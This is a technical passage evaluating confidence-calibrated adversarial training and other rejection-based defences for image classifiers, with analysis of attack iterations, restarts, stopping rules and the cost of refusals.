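CCAT was better on one dataset out of three. Its lead on SVHN is far too large to come from the choice of 1,000 images, which for a single figure near 39% gives a margin of about three points either way. On CIFAR-10 it was worse, and on MNIST it let through more than four times as many mistakes. (The running text of the paper gives 67.9% for CCAT on CIFAR-10 instead of the 68.4% in its main table, a difference of about five images that does not affect the comparison.)

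The CIFAR-10 baseline was also not especially strong. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reported a robust error of 54.2% at nearly the same limit, with a model that had to classify every input. They used a different network and a weaker attack, so the figures are not directly comparable, but CCAT's 68.4% would not have been an advance on CIFAR-10 even in 2020. CCAT was a mixed success as a defence against the attack it was trained on.

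### Attacks unseen in training

The case for CCAT depends on how well it works against attacks not used in training, as the published title, *Generalizing to Unseen Attacks*, suggests. Stutz and colleagues doubled the L∞ limit on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and tested changes measured by L2, L1 and L0. The table shows the thresholded robust error at 99% TPR for two of these tests.

| Dataset | Unseen attack | CCAT | Half-clean adversarial training |
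|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞ up to 0.06 | 53.1% | 88.4% |
| SVHN | L2 up to 2 | 29.0% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ up to 0.06 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 up to 2 | 52.2% | 98.4% |

Adversarial training failed almost completely under the L2 attack. An L2 limit of 2 lets an attacker change 100 pixel values by 0.2 each, nearly seven times the change that the L∞ limit allowed during training, and the model had never learned to classify such images. It still labelled them with enough confidence to pass the threshold, while CCAT rejected many of them.

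CCAT's own L2 error figures are too low because they leave out mistakes found under the L∞ limit, which also lie within the L2 limit. Including them raises the error to at least about 39% on SVHN and 68% on CIFAR-10, but it is still far lower than adversarial training's on both datasets.

The results for the larger L∞ limit give less support to the idea that uncertainty extends outward. It seems to have done so to some extent on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 an error of 92.4% leaves very little robustness, and CCAT's lead of 1.3 points is within the margin of error. Stutz and colleagues claim that robustness generalises beyond the threat model used in training. The results support this claim much more strongly for changes of a different shape than for larger changes of the same kind.

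They also tested "distal" adversarial examples, for which the attacker starts from random noise instead of a test image and maximises the model's confidence in any class. No class is correct for such an image, so the score is the share of these images that the model accepts at its usual threshold. They report improvements over adversarial training on distal examples, on ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, and on adversarial frames, where the attacker repaints only the border of a picture.

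In the doctoral thesis *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Stutz (2022) later summarised CCAT as a method that "successfully rejects adversarial, corrupted as well as out-of-distribution examples". This is generous for adversarial examples, because attacks could still cause a misclassification that CCAT fails to reject on 39.1% of SVHN inputs and 68.4% of CIFAR-10 inputs. Stutz also concedes that even robust models do not guarantee safe deployment, and goes on to methods with statistical guarantees.

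### Two detectors for comparison

A model that rejects inputs should also be compared with other models that reject, so Stutz and colleagues included two detectors that were well known at the time. Both compute statistics from a network's inner layers and use them to separate clean from adversarial images. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses the distances from an image's activations to those of its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it. The other, which they call MAHA, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between an image's activations and the average for a class, scaled by how much the activations normally vary.

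At 99% TPR under the L∞ attacks, LID had a thresholded robust error of 91.0% on SVHN and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. For MAHA, the figures were 73.0% and 94.1%. Both did much worse than CCAT, and worse than adversarial training with a simple confidence threshold.

The comparison may have understated the detectors' errors. In the code released by Stutz and colleagues, an attack's objective receives only the classifier's scores and the change to the image, not a detector's statistics. If they attacked LID and MAHA with the same objectives, the attacks were not designed to evade detection but succeeded anyway, and including the detector in the objective could only have raised the errors. The result is sound evidence against the two detectors but weaker evidence for CCAT, because outperforming defences of this kind was not difficult.

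### What the threshold contributes

Stutz and colleagues also measured robust error under PGD-Conf with the threshold switched off, so that the model had to answer every time.

| Dataset | Model | No threshold | 99% TPR threshold | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CCAT | 91.0% | 38.5% | 52.5 |
| SVHN | Half-clean adversarial training | 56.9% | 54.9% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 95.0% | 63.0% | 32.0 |
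| CIFAR-10 | Half-clean adversarial training | 61.3% | 60.9% | 0.4 |

CCAT's robustness comes almost entirely from rejecting low-confidence images. Without the threshold, its error on both datasets was higher than the 90% that random guessing among the ten classes would give. We would expect this from its training, which does almost nothing to keep the true class most probable once a change is larger than a fifth of the budget. If an altered image gets probabilities of 0.11 for a wrong class and 0.10 for the true class, the model is very close to its training target, but the standard measure still counts an error.

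The true figures without a threshold may be higher still. PGD-Conf searches for the image on which a wrong class has the highest probability. When the model must always answer, an image on which a wrong class has a probability of only 0.11 is just as good for the attacker, provided the true class has less. Cross-entropy is then the more natural objective.

The threshold does little for the adversarially trained models because they are trained to be confident on altered images. When such a model misclassifies an altered image, its confidence is usually about as high as on many clean images that it classifies correctly. A threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images therefore also accepts nearly all of the mistakes. Simply adding a reject option to an existing defence may thus achieve nothing, and applying the same threshold rule to both models still favours the one trained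 to work with it. The comparison is fair for complete systems, but it does not show that CCAT is better at recognising house numbers under attack, and the figures without a threshold suggest that it is worse.

### Other true positive rates

CCAT relies heavily on its threshold, but its error on SVHN fell only slightly, from 39.1% to 37.6%, when Stutz and colleagues repeated the evaluation at a TPR of 98%.

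The small fall means that the attack's best wrong answer had a confidence between the two thresholds for only about 15 of the 1,000 images. For most of the others, the attack found either a mistake that clearly passed or nothing close to passing. The reported result therefore did not depend on a lucky choice of threshold.

It also means that a stricter threshold is a poor way to make CCAT safer. It adds 1.5 points of robustness but makes the model refuse up to one more of every hundred clean images that it would have classified correctly. Robust error with detection counts each such refusal as a full error, so about two thirds of the gain could disappear.

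### Broken, competitive or nearly perfect

The SVHN results for CCAT include four figures for the same trained network at the same L∞ limit of 0.03.

| Attack | Threshold | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Conf | none | 91.0% |
| All seven attacks, pooled | 99% TPR | 39.1% |
| PGD-Conf | 99% TPR | 38.5% |
| PGD-CE | 99% TPR | 2.6% |

An evaluator who ignores the reject option would conclude that the model is broken. One who applies the threshold but uses the standard attack would conclude that it is almost perfectly robust, about 20 times better than adversarial training. Both would have run a recognised attack correctly and within the stated limit. Only the two figures in the middle come from an attack that searches for wrong answers the system accepts, which are the ones that would harm a user. By those figures, CCAT is competitive.

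Relying on the 2.6% figure is the more serious of the two mistakes. It reflects the weakness of the attack, and it is the wrong figure for any use of the network on hostile inputs because the attacker can choose the other objective. The 91.0% describes a real property of the network, which matters if somebody deploys it without a reject option or if a refusal is as harmful as an error.

Both mistakes are easy to make with the code released by Stutz and colleagues. Its introductory example loads the MNIST version of CCAT, attacks it with cross-entropy and prints the robust error without a threshold. A later example adds the 99% TPR threshold but keeps the cross-entropy objective. It is meant to compare attacks under the four distance measures, but the loop passes the L∞ attack to the test function each time, so the lines labelled L2, L1 and L0 also show L∞ results. These short demonstrations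 are separate from the scripts for the published experiments, so they do not cast doubt on the paper's tables. However, a researcher who adapted the later example to test a new model would get plausible numbers for L2, L1 and L0 attacks that had not been run.

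## How many iterations and restarts an attack needs

Even an attack with the right objective finds few errors if it stops too early or starts from a poor starting point. Stutz and colleagues tested PGD-Conf, their confidence-maximising attack, on SVHN with different numbers of iterations. All runs in the table started from the clean image and used momentum, backtracking and an L∞ limit of 0.03. The figures are thresholded robust errors at 99% TPR. The last column is for a variant of adversarial training that uses examples from PGD-Conf instead of the usual cross-entropy attack.

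| Iterations | CCAT | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with PGD-Conf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 46.2% | 40.5% |
| 1,000 | 22.8% | 49.9% | 46.9% |
| 2,000 | 23.3% | 50.1% | 47.3% |

Against ordinary adversarial training, 40 iterations find about three quarters of the errors that 2,000 iterations find. Against CCAT they find about a sixth.

In the CCAT column, the error barely changes between 40 and 200 iterations. Doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 would have broken at most about ten more images in 1,000, so an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the attack had converged at 5%. But the next 800 iterations more than quadrupled the error. This is probably because CCAT gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes over most of the permitted region, which leaves little to guide the search until it comes near a small area where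 the model makes confident mistakes.

Comparisons between defences also change with the number of iterations. CCAT's lead over adversarial training is 34 points at 40 iterations, 41 at 200 and 27 at 2,000. The gap between the two kinds of adversarial training shrinks from 11 points at 40 iterations to less than three at 2,000, so training on PGD-Conf examples looks more beneficial when the attack is shorter.

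The number of iterations needed also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training had an error of 60.9% after 40 iterations and 60.8% after 2,000, so 40 were enough. On MNIST, CCAT's error rose from 0.2% at 40 iterations to 1.4% at 200 and 4.6% at 1,000, then stayed there.

### Undefended models

The effect of extra steps varies just as much among models without any defence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They trained a linear classifier on top of each and attacked it with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps, while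 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20.

The survival rate at 10 steps gave no warning of these falls. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 would mean a perfect match between the two rankings and 0 no relation. A better predictor was how much the ten-step attack gained over a single step. Huang and colleagues call this drift and define it as

$$\rho=\frac{D_{\text{PGD}}-D_{\text{one step}}}{L},$$

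where each *D* is the amount by which an attack reduces the true class's lead over its nearest competitor, and *L* is the largest reduction that the gradient at the clean image predicts. If *L* is 2, a single step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 3.5, the drift is 1. A large value means that the attack gained a lot by changing direction along the way, so further steps may well gain more. The median drift of an encoder had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss.

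This is useful because the long attack took 41.03 GPU-hours for the whole set, compared with 2.15 for the short one. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would include 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by survival rate would include five, about as many as a random choice. However, low drift does not show that a new defence is robust. On CCAT, the first 200 iterations raise confidence in a wrong class very little for most images, so a similar measure based on confidence could be low just before the error jumps.

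### Backtracking and starting points

Stutz and colleagues also ran their attack with parts removed. Backtracking needs an extra forward pass per iteration to check whether a step helped, so they allowed 60 iterations without it for every 40 with it.

| Attack from the clean image | Iterations | CCAT, SVHN | Adversarial training, SVHN | Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither momentum nor backtracking | 60 | 2.6% | 29.9% | 57.4% |
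| Neither momentum nor backtracking | 300 | 2.6% | 30.8% | 57.6% |
| Momentum only | 60 | 2.6% | 37.7% | 60.9% |
| Momentum only | 300 | 2.6% | 38.1% | 60.9% |
| Both | 40 | 4.0% | 38.4% | 60.9% |
| Both | 200 | 5.0% | 46.2% | 60.8% |

The SVHN figures for adversarial training show that an attack can stop improving while still far from the worst case. With momentum only, five times as many iterations raised the error by just 0.4 points, to 38.1%. For the same computation, the version with backtracking found an error of 46.2%.

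For CCAT, the attack that gave 2.6% probably found nothing. The model gets 2.1% of clean images wrong above the threshold on a larger part of the test set, so ordinary mistakes could account for the whole figure. Stutz and colleagues conclude that backtracking is essential against CCAT, but their experiment supports this only in part. They did not run the attack without backtracking for the 1,000 iterations that gave 22.8%, so the fair comparison for 2.6% is with 4.0% and 5.0%.

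The starting point made a larger difference. After 2,000 iterations, the error for CCAT was 23.3% when the attack started from the clean image, but only 5.2% when it started from a single random point. Many random starting points lie in a flat region where CCAT has learned to be uncertain, and the search may never leave it. For adversarial training, the random start gave a slightly higher error than the clean image, 51.8% against 50.1%.

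The usual advice to start from random points would therefore have misled an evaluator who made only one run against CCAT. The choice hardly matters on adversarially trained models. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) switched random starts on and off in AutoAttack on three such models for CIFAR-10, and the final success rate changed by about 0.1 points. Including both kinds of start takes little extra effort, and an evaluator can't know which one was needed until the results are in.

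### Step size and searches that go in circles

An attack can also fail because its steps are the wrong length. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, ten-iteration attacks within an L∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) succeeded 64.8% of the time with a step of 0.01, 57.6% with 0.03 and 40.1% with 0.05. The longest step exceeds the limit, so each iteration moves a pixel value most of the way across its permitted range.

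Plain PGD with a fixed step can get stuck even when the step is reasonable. Suppose the best change to one pixel value is 0.013 and the step is 0.01. From 0.01, the search overshoots to 0.02, returns to 0.01, and repeats this for ever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop the search when it returns to a point it has already visited. With a fixed step and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so the search would repeat the same loop and never succeed if it had not done so already.

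Their program stores a short code for every point and ends the run at the first repeat. It gives the same answer as the full run with up to 96% less computation. This saving is possible because images vary so much in how many iterations they need. On an undefended ImageNet network, the median was three iterations, but some images took thousands.

A repeated point proves that continuing from the same start with the same step size will find nothing new. The image may still have an adversarial example between the points of the loop, so the saved computation is best used on another start or a smaller step. The proof does not cover defences that use randomness, or PGD-Conf, whose momentum and changing step size mean that the same point can lead to different next points.

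Loops also make it risky to judge convergence from the attack's loss, because the average loss levels off even if many of the searches are looping. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, records every iteration of 20-step attacks on a small network for pictures of clothing, and takes the levelling of the loss as a sign that 20 steps were enough.

The same study reports that two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves under attacks with a limit of 0.1, where their robust accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. It contrasts these curves with robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but those come from attacks with a limit of 0.2. The study also records the iteration at which each image first fails, which is more useful for deciding when to stop. If images are still failing for the first time near the end of the run, the run was too short.

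### What restarts can and cannot do

Restarts matter when the result of a search depends on where it begins. On SVHN, pooling all the runs instead of using only the best one raised the measured error much more for CCAT (from 23.6% to 39.1%) than for adversarial training (from 52.1% to 56.0%). The five best runs against adversarial training were within 0.7 points of one another, while the second-best run against CCAT was 9.9 points below the best, at 13.7%.

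If each restart breaks a given image with probability *p*, and the restarts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* restarts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance per restart | Ten restarts | Fifty restarts | Restarts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 92% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

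The last row matters most. The chance of finding the mistakes that matter is zero or negligible if the objective leads away from them or the step is too long to land on them. This is probably why fifty runs of cross-entropy PGD against CCAT found no more mistakes than one short run of PGD-Conf without backtracking.

By the same formula, if an attack fails on an image from 50 random starts, its success rate per start could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. After ten failed starts, the upper limit is about 26%.

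It is hard to predict how many more images further restarts would break. On SVHN, the run from the clean image gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, and ten random starts raised it to 38.5%. If all the images left unbroken by the first run were equally easy to break, each start would have about a 2% chance of breaking any one of them, and fifty starts would bring the error to about 74%. But the ten starts may already have broken every image that random starts can break, in which case fifty would leave the error at 38.5%. Both cases fit the published totals. An evaluator could distinguish between them by plotting the error after each restart, since the curve would still be rising in the first case and flat in the second.

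### Published advice from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Carlini recommended running attacks for at least 1,000 iterations, and Doldo and colleagues still cite that figure as best practice. They point out that 1,000 iterations on the ImageNet test set take about as many passes through the network as 100 epochs of training.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations and checking that doubling the number does not increase it, instead of using a fixed number. They say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet within 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, but mention one that needed a million. They also report that at least ten random starting points had worked well in earlier studies. They argue for long attacks because an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000 in few realistic situations.

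Recent work has not settled on a number of iterations or restarts. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the total number of queries per image at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 and builds a set of attacks to make the best use of them. Each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one query. The attacks search for the smallest change that causes a mistake. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever block of queries brings the greatest improvement per query on 17 training models.

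Each attack set's score compares its result with the best result from the whole pool of attacks. On 13 models not used to build the sets, raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 increased the average score from 99.29% to 99.57% under L∞ and from 97.83% to 98.94% under L1. The sets were therefore close to the pool's best result even at the lowest budget.

At 12,000 queries under L∞, the procedure spent 8,700 on random restarts. Under L2 it spent 4,000 on restarts and 4,700 on runs aimed at particular wrong classes. These results favour varied runs over longer ones, but Scionis and colleagues capped every run at 500 steps, so the procedure could not have chosen a longer one. They also warn that their pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks, does not faithfully test defences that mask gradients. Their finding that extra queries bring small gains is based mostly on adversarially trained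 models, and a defence like CCAT may not behave the same way.

The table converts several settings into passes per image, assuming no run stops early. A plain PGD iteration takes two passes, and one with backtracking takes three.

| Evaluation | Setting | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 20 iterations, 3 starts | 120 |
| Huang and colleagues, short attack | 10 iterations, 5 starts, 2 step sizes | 200 |
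| Huang and colleagues, long attack | 200 iterations, 5 starts, 2 step sizes | 4,000 |
| Scionis and colleagues, largest budget | several attacks of up to 500 steps | 12,000 |
| 1,000 iterations from ten starts, as the 2018 and 2019 advice suggests | plain PGD | 20,000 |
| Stutz and colleagues, PGD-Conf alone | 1,000 iterations with backtracking, 11 starts | 33,000 |

The settings from 2026 all use less compute than the older advice recommends. They may be enough for the models they were tested on, but they are a poor reason to use 20 iterations on an unfamiliar defence, since 200 iterations of a better attack found almost nothing against CCAT.

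### A stopping rule

The doubling test is reasonable, but the SVHN results show that an attack can pass it too early. The curve may be flat before a late jump, or it may level off because the attack has reached its own limit. It is safer to treat a flat curve as a reason to change the attack.

1. Choose the objective to match what the defence accepts. Run the attack from the clean image and from several random points, and keep the best image from each run.
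2. Double the number of iterations and plot the pooled error against the total computation. Continue to at least 1,000 iterations, even if the curve looks flat before then.
3. When more iterations stop helping, double the number of restarts until these stop helping too.
4. Change one thing about the search, such as the objective, the step size, the kind of starting point or the use of gradients. If this breaks new images, go back to step 2 with the new attack.
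5. Stop when several different changes have added nothing, and publish the curve along with the final figure.

Melis and colleagues' experiment supports the fourth step. On their three adversarially trained models under L∞, the first two stages of AutoAttack used between 1,260 and 1,440 queries per image. The other two stages used at least 4,400 more and raised the success rate by at most 0.1 points. On a fourth model, which obscures its gradients, the third stage added nothing, but the last stage, the gradient-free Square attack, raised success from 75.6% to 86.5% with about 550 more queries per image on average. An evaluator who only extended the gradient attacks would probably have missed most of the images that Square added.

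The minimum of 1,000 iterations in step 2 comes from experience with a few defences, and another defence might have its late jump at 5,000. A more direct check is to test the attack on a version of the model that is certain to have an adversarial example near every image, as Zhang and colleagues did with *Ensemble everything everywhere*. If the attack misses many of those examples, a flat curve on the real model is weak evidence that the attack has converged.

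### Sampling error

The choice of test images adds a second kind of uncertainty. For an error rate *e* measured on *N* images, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{N}}.$$

This is why CCAT's 39.1% on 1,000 images has a three-point margin, a range of 36% to 42%. The margin would be almost ten points with 100 images and about one point with 10,000.

The range doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attacks missed, so the true error could be well above 42%, but it is unlikely to be below 36%. If computing time is limited, attacking 1,000 images thoroughly is often better than attacking 10,000 superficially.

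The three-point margin also doesn't apply when deciding whether an attack has levelled off. If an evaluator doubles the budget on the same 1,000 images and keeps the earlier successes, five newly broken images are five definite successes, even though they raise the error by only half a point. If doubling the budget breaks no new images in that sample, it could still break up to about 0.3% more of all images. With a sample of 100, the limit is about 3%, so an evaluator can miss slow progress.

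### Comparing two defences

An evaluator comparing defences can give each the same amount of computation or attack each one until its error stops rising. Equal computation is easy to check and prevents researchers from attacking a rival's model harder than their own. It is also a meaningful test if real attackers are limited, for example by a service that allows only a few thousand queries. But for white-box attackers, it favours defences that are slow to attack. On SVHN, CCAT's error was about a ninth of adversarial training's at 200 iterations but nearly half at 2,000.

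To measure how many inputs have an adversarial example, an evaluation should spend enough computation on each defence for its curve to level off. Stutz and colleagues instead ran the same set of attacks on both models, after finding that 200 iterations were sufficient for adversarial training but that CCAT needed up to 1,000. On SVHN, adversarial training still lost another 3.7 points between 200 and 1,000 iterations, but the full evaluation included the longer runs for both models. The best single run found 93% of the pooled errors for adversarial training and 60% for CCAT. More attacks would therefore probably have raised CCAT's error by more, so CCAT's published lead of 16.9 points is more likely to be too large than too small. A stronger attack from 2023 did find more errors in CCAT.

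AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so it spends more queries on images that are harder to attack. In Scionis and colleagues' tests under L∞, it used an average of 192 queries per image on a model with no robustness and 6,691 on one with 67.8% robust accuracy. From these figures, we can estimate that an image that survives all four attacks takes roughly 9,800 queries. This maximum is fixed in advance, so it can be too low for a defence that is unusually hard to search.

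A comparison can sometimes end early, because more queries can't raise a model's measured robustness if the evaluator keeps earlier successes. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest attacking a new candidate with 4,000 queries and rejecting it if its robust accuracy is already below that of an established model after 12,000, at every perturbation size. In their example, this saves two thirds of the queries. The rejection holds only for 12,000 queries of the same attack, because a longer or different attack might lower the established model's accuracy more than the candidate's. The shortcut is safest when the established model's robust accuracy has stopped falling with more queries.

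## Stronger attacks on the same defence, and the cost of rejection

CCAT's 2020 error figures depend on the attacks its developers chose. Three years later, Chen and colleagues trained new CCAT models with the original settings and ran two attacks on each. The first was the developers' own confidence-maximising PGD with backtracking, run for 1,000 iterations with ten random restarts. The second was a new high-confidence misclassification attack, which searches for a confident mistake in each wrong class separately and runs each search with three step sizes.

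The table gives robust accuracy with detection (one minus the robust error with detection), so higher is better for the defence. The last column is for conventional adversarial training with a confidence threshold, under the new attack and AutoAttack together.

| Dataset | L∞ limit | CCAT, original attack | CCAT, new attack | Adversarial training with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (used in training) | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
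| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 8/255 (used in training) | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (used in training) | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

On SVHN, doubling the limit lowered CCAT's accuracy under the original attack by only 1.8 points. Doubling it should let an attack break many more images, so the small drop was a sign that the attack's search was failing. The new attack lowered accuracy to 9.1%, and adding AutoAttack lowered it to 5.5%.

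This weakens much of the case for using CCAT against larger changes. In the 2020 experiment, its thresholded robust error on SVHN at the doubled limit was 53.1%, compared with 88.4% for adversarial training. In the 2023 comparison, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training at the doubled limit on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. It still did better on MNIST, where it withstood the attack on three quarters of the digits at a limit of 0.4, while adversarial training failed on all of them.

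### Which change made the attack stronger

The new attack maximises the logarithm of a wrong class's probability instead of the probability itself, but this is unlikely to explain its success. For a wrong class *j*,

$$\nabla\log f_j(x)=\frac{\nabla f_j(x)}{f_j(x)}.$$

Dividing the gradient by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and the basic step under an L∞ limit uses only the sign of each entry. The logarithm could matter only if a probability were so small that the computer rounded its gradient to zero.

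The two attacks also differ in several other ways.

| | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes | one search, which follows the most probable wrong class | nine searches, one for each wrong class |
| Initial step size, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 |
| Initial step size, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 |
| After a step that does not help | go back and divide the step by 1.1 | continue |
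| Iterations per run | 1,000 | 200 |
| Random starts per search | 10 | 5 |

A step of 0.001 is very short for MNIST. Getting from the clean image to the limit of 0.3 takes at least 300 such steps, and backtracking can only shorten them, to about a tenth of their original length after 24 failures. Even the shortest new step on MNIST is five times as long as the old one, so if step size were the main reason for the improvement, the gain should have been largest there. It was only 5.3 points at the training limit, compared with 18.8 on SVHN and 16.0 on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence against step size as the main reason, because MNIST may have fewer confident mistakes to find.

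Results from Pang suggest that how an attack handles target classes matters. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, with thresholds at 95% TPR, CCAT's accuracy fell from 51.7% under ordinary PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts to 34.2% under an attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn. For TRADES with a confidence threshold, the same change of attack lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. A plausible explanation is that CCAT's probabilities are nearly uniform, which makes it hard for a single search to find a class that can reach a high probability. But the two attacks probably also used different losses, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect either.

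The new attack also uses about twice as much computation as the original. With nine classes, three step sizes, six starts and 200 iterations, it makes 64,800 passes through the network per image, against about 30,000. The sixth start is the clean image, which Chen and colleagues mention for their own attack but not for their run of the original. In 2020, this start had been far more effective against CCAT than a single random start.

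They changed all of this at once, so their results do not separate the causes. An evaluator could separate them by running the nine targeted searches with only the old step size, and the single untargeted search with all three new step sizes. The new attack does not use backtracking, which Stutz and colleagues considered essential against CCAT in 2020, yet it finds more mistakes in runs a fifth as long.

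### Comparing the figures from 2020 and 2023

CCAT's thresholded robust error on SVHN was 39.1% in 2020, and the 2023 accuracy of 45.3% corresponds to an error of 54.7%. The 15.6-point difference does not measure the effect of the new attack, because the two studies used different measures, thresholds and trained networks.

The choice of measure accounts for at most 7.7 points, the share of clean images that the retrained SVHN model rejects. Its thresholded robust error under the new attack is therefore between about 47% and 55%. The 95% TPR threshold used in 2023 has the opposite effect, because it makes it harder to get a mistake accepted. Correcting for the difference between the networks would require attacking the original ones again. The sound comparison is between the two CCAT columns in the table above, where only the attack differs.

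### The cost of CCAT's refusals

None of the figures so far include a penalty for rejecting an altered image. When Chen and colleagues added one, CCAT's tendency to reject barely altered digits counted heavily against it.

At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, CCAT's total robust loss is 0.168 if only refusals of clean images count. If refusals of images perturbed by up to 1% of that limit also count, the loss is 0.172. It rises to 0.926 at 5% of the limit, a change of up to 0.015 per pixel, and to 1.000 at 10%. Over the same range, the loss for adversarial training with a confidence threshold rises only from 0.084 to 0.085. An attacker can therefore make a CCAT system refuse almost any digit with a change far too small to obscure it.

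On SVHN and CIFAR-10, CCAT's loss is already 1.000 at 5% of the 8/255 budget. A change of that size is less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale, so an ordinary image file cannot store it, and the result applies directly only if the attacker can give the network unrounded numbers. The loss is also 1.000 at 15% of the budget, which is slightly more than one step, though rounding the altered images might undo some of the attacks.

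Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, found the same behaviour with attacks that were not designed to cause rejections. They altered MNIST digits by up to 0.05 per pixel to fool a separate network, then gave them to CCAT. CCAT classified 91.2% of the altered digits correctly with no threshold, but rejected all of them at a threshold of 0.3, which rejected only 0.1% of clean digits.

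Their own system tries to correct errors instead of rejecting images. Sixteen networks each make a yes-or-no classification of the image, such as whether it belongs to one particular half of the classes. Their outputs form a 16-bit string, and each class has its own codeword. Any two codewords differ in at least eight places, so the system can correct up to three wrong bits. If the string differs from every codeword in more than three places, the system rejects the image. On the same altered digits, it classified 97.6% correctly and 1.6% incorrectly, and rejected 0.8%.

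At a limit of 0.3 the comparison reverses. CCAT still refused everything, while the error-correcting system gave wrong answers on 87.1% of the digits, or 43.5% with error correction switched off. None of these attacks searched for confident mistakes, so CCAT's zero errors are weak evidence that it is robust. But anyone can confirm the refusals by running the model.

### Rejecting inputs with inconsistent predictions

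Chen and colleagues designed consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) to avoid rejecting images that the model could classify correctly. CPR runs a short PGD search around the input and rejects the input if the search ends at a different class. It needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to any robust network.

The table compares total robust loss (lower is better) at the limits used in training. "Threshold" means adversarial training with a confidence threshold, and "CPR" means adversarial training with consistency-based rejection.

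| Dataset | Defence | Only clean refusals count | Refusals within 5% of the budget count | Ramp loss, *t* = 2 | Ramp loss, *t* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| MNIST | Threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| MNIST | CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.059 |
| SVHN | CCAT | 0.547 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.956 |
| SVHN | Threshold | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.540 |
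| SVHN | CPR | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.444 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | Threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.503 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.435 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone had a robust accuracy of 47.6%. Adding a confidence threshold raised this to 50.0% with detection, and adding CPR raised it to 56.7%. Such a gain is plausible in theory. CPR's consistency radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.0055, or 1.4/255. If its search were perfect, an attacker could get a mistake accepted within 8/255 only on images that the underlying network misclassifies within 6.6/255.

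CPR's most striking result has the same explanation. On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, adversarial training alone has a robust accuracy of zero, but adding CPR raises it to 90.4% with detection. The consistency radius on MNIST is 0.1, so a perfect CPR at 0.4 would do at least as well as the network alone at 0.3, where the network's robust accuracy is 84.7%. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the radius is too small to help much at the doubled limit of 16/255, and CPR still fails on more than 80% of images.

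CPR does worse than a plain threshold in one of the comparisons in the table, the MNIST ramp loss with *t* = 2. CPR rejects many digits after a fairly large change, and this loss still penalises those rejections to some extent. The gap is wider with a linear ramp (*t* = 1), where the loss is 0.295 for CPR and 0.117 for the threshold. A developer therefore has to know how heavily to penalise rejections before choosing between the two on MNIST.

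### How well CPR was attacked

The attacks described earlier look for wrong answers that pass CPR's consistency check. Chen and colleagues also tried three ways to make CPR refuse to answer.

- Lower the model's confidence on the altered image *z*.
- Lower its confidence on both *z* and the image *T*(*z*) where CPR's own search ends.
- For each class, raise the probability on *z* and lower it on *T*(*z*), so that the two predictions disagree.

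The table gives robust accuracy when every refusal within the full budget counts as an error, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Each value also includes the attacks that look for misclassified inputs the defence accepts.

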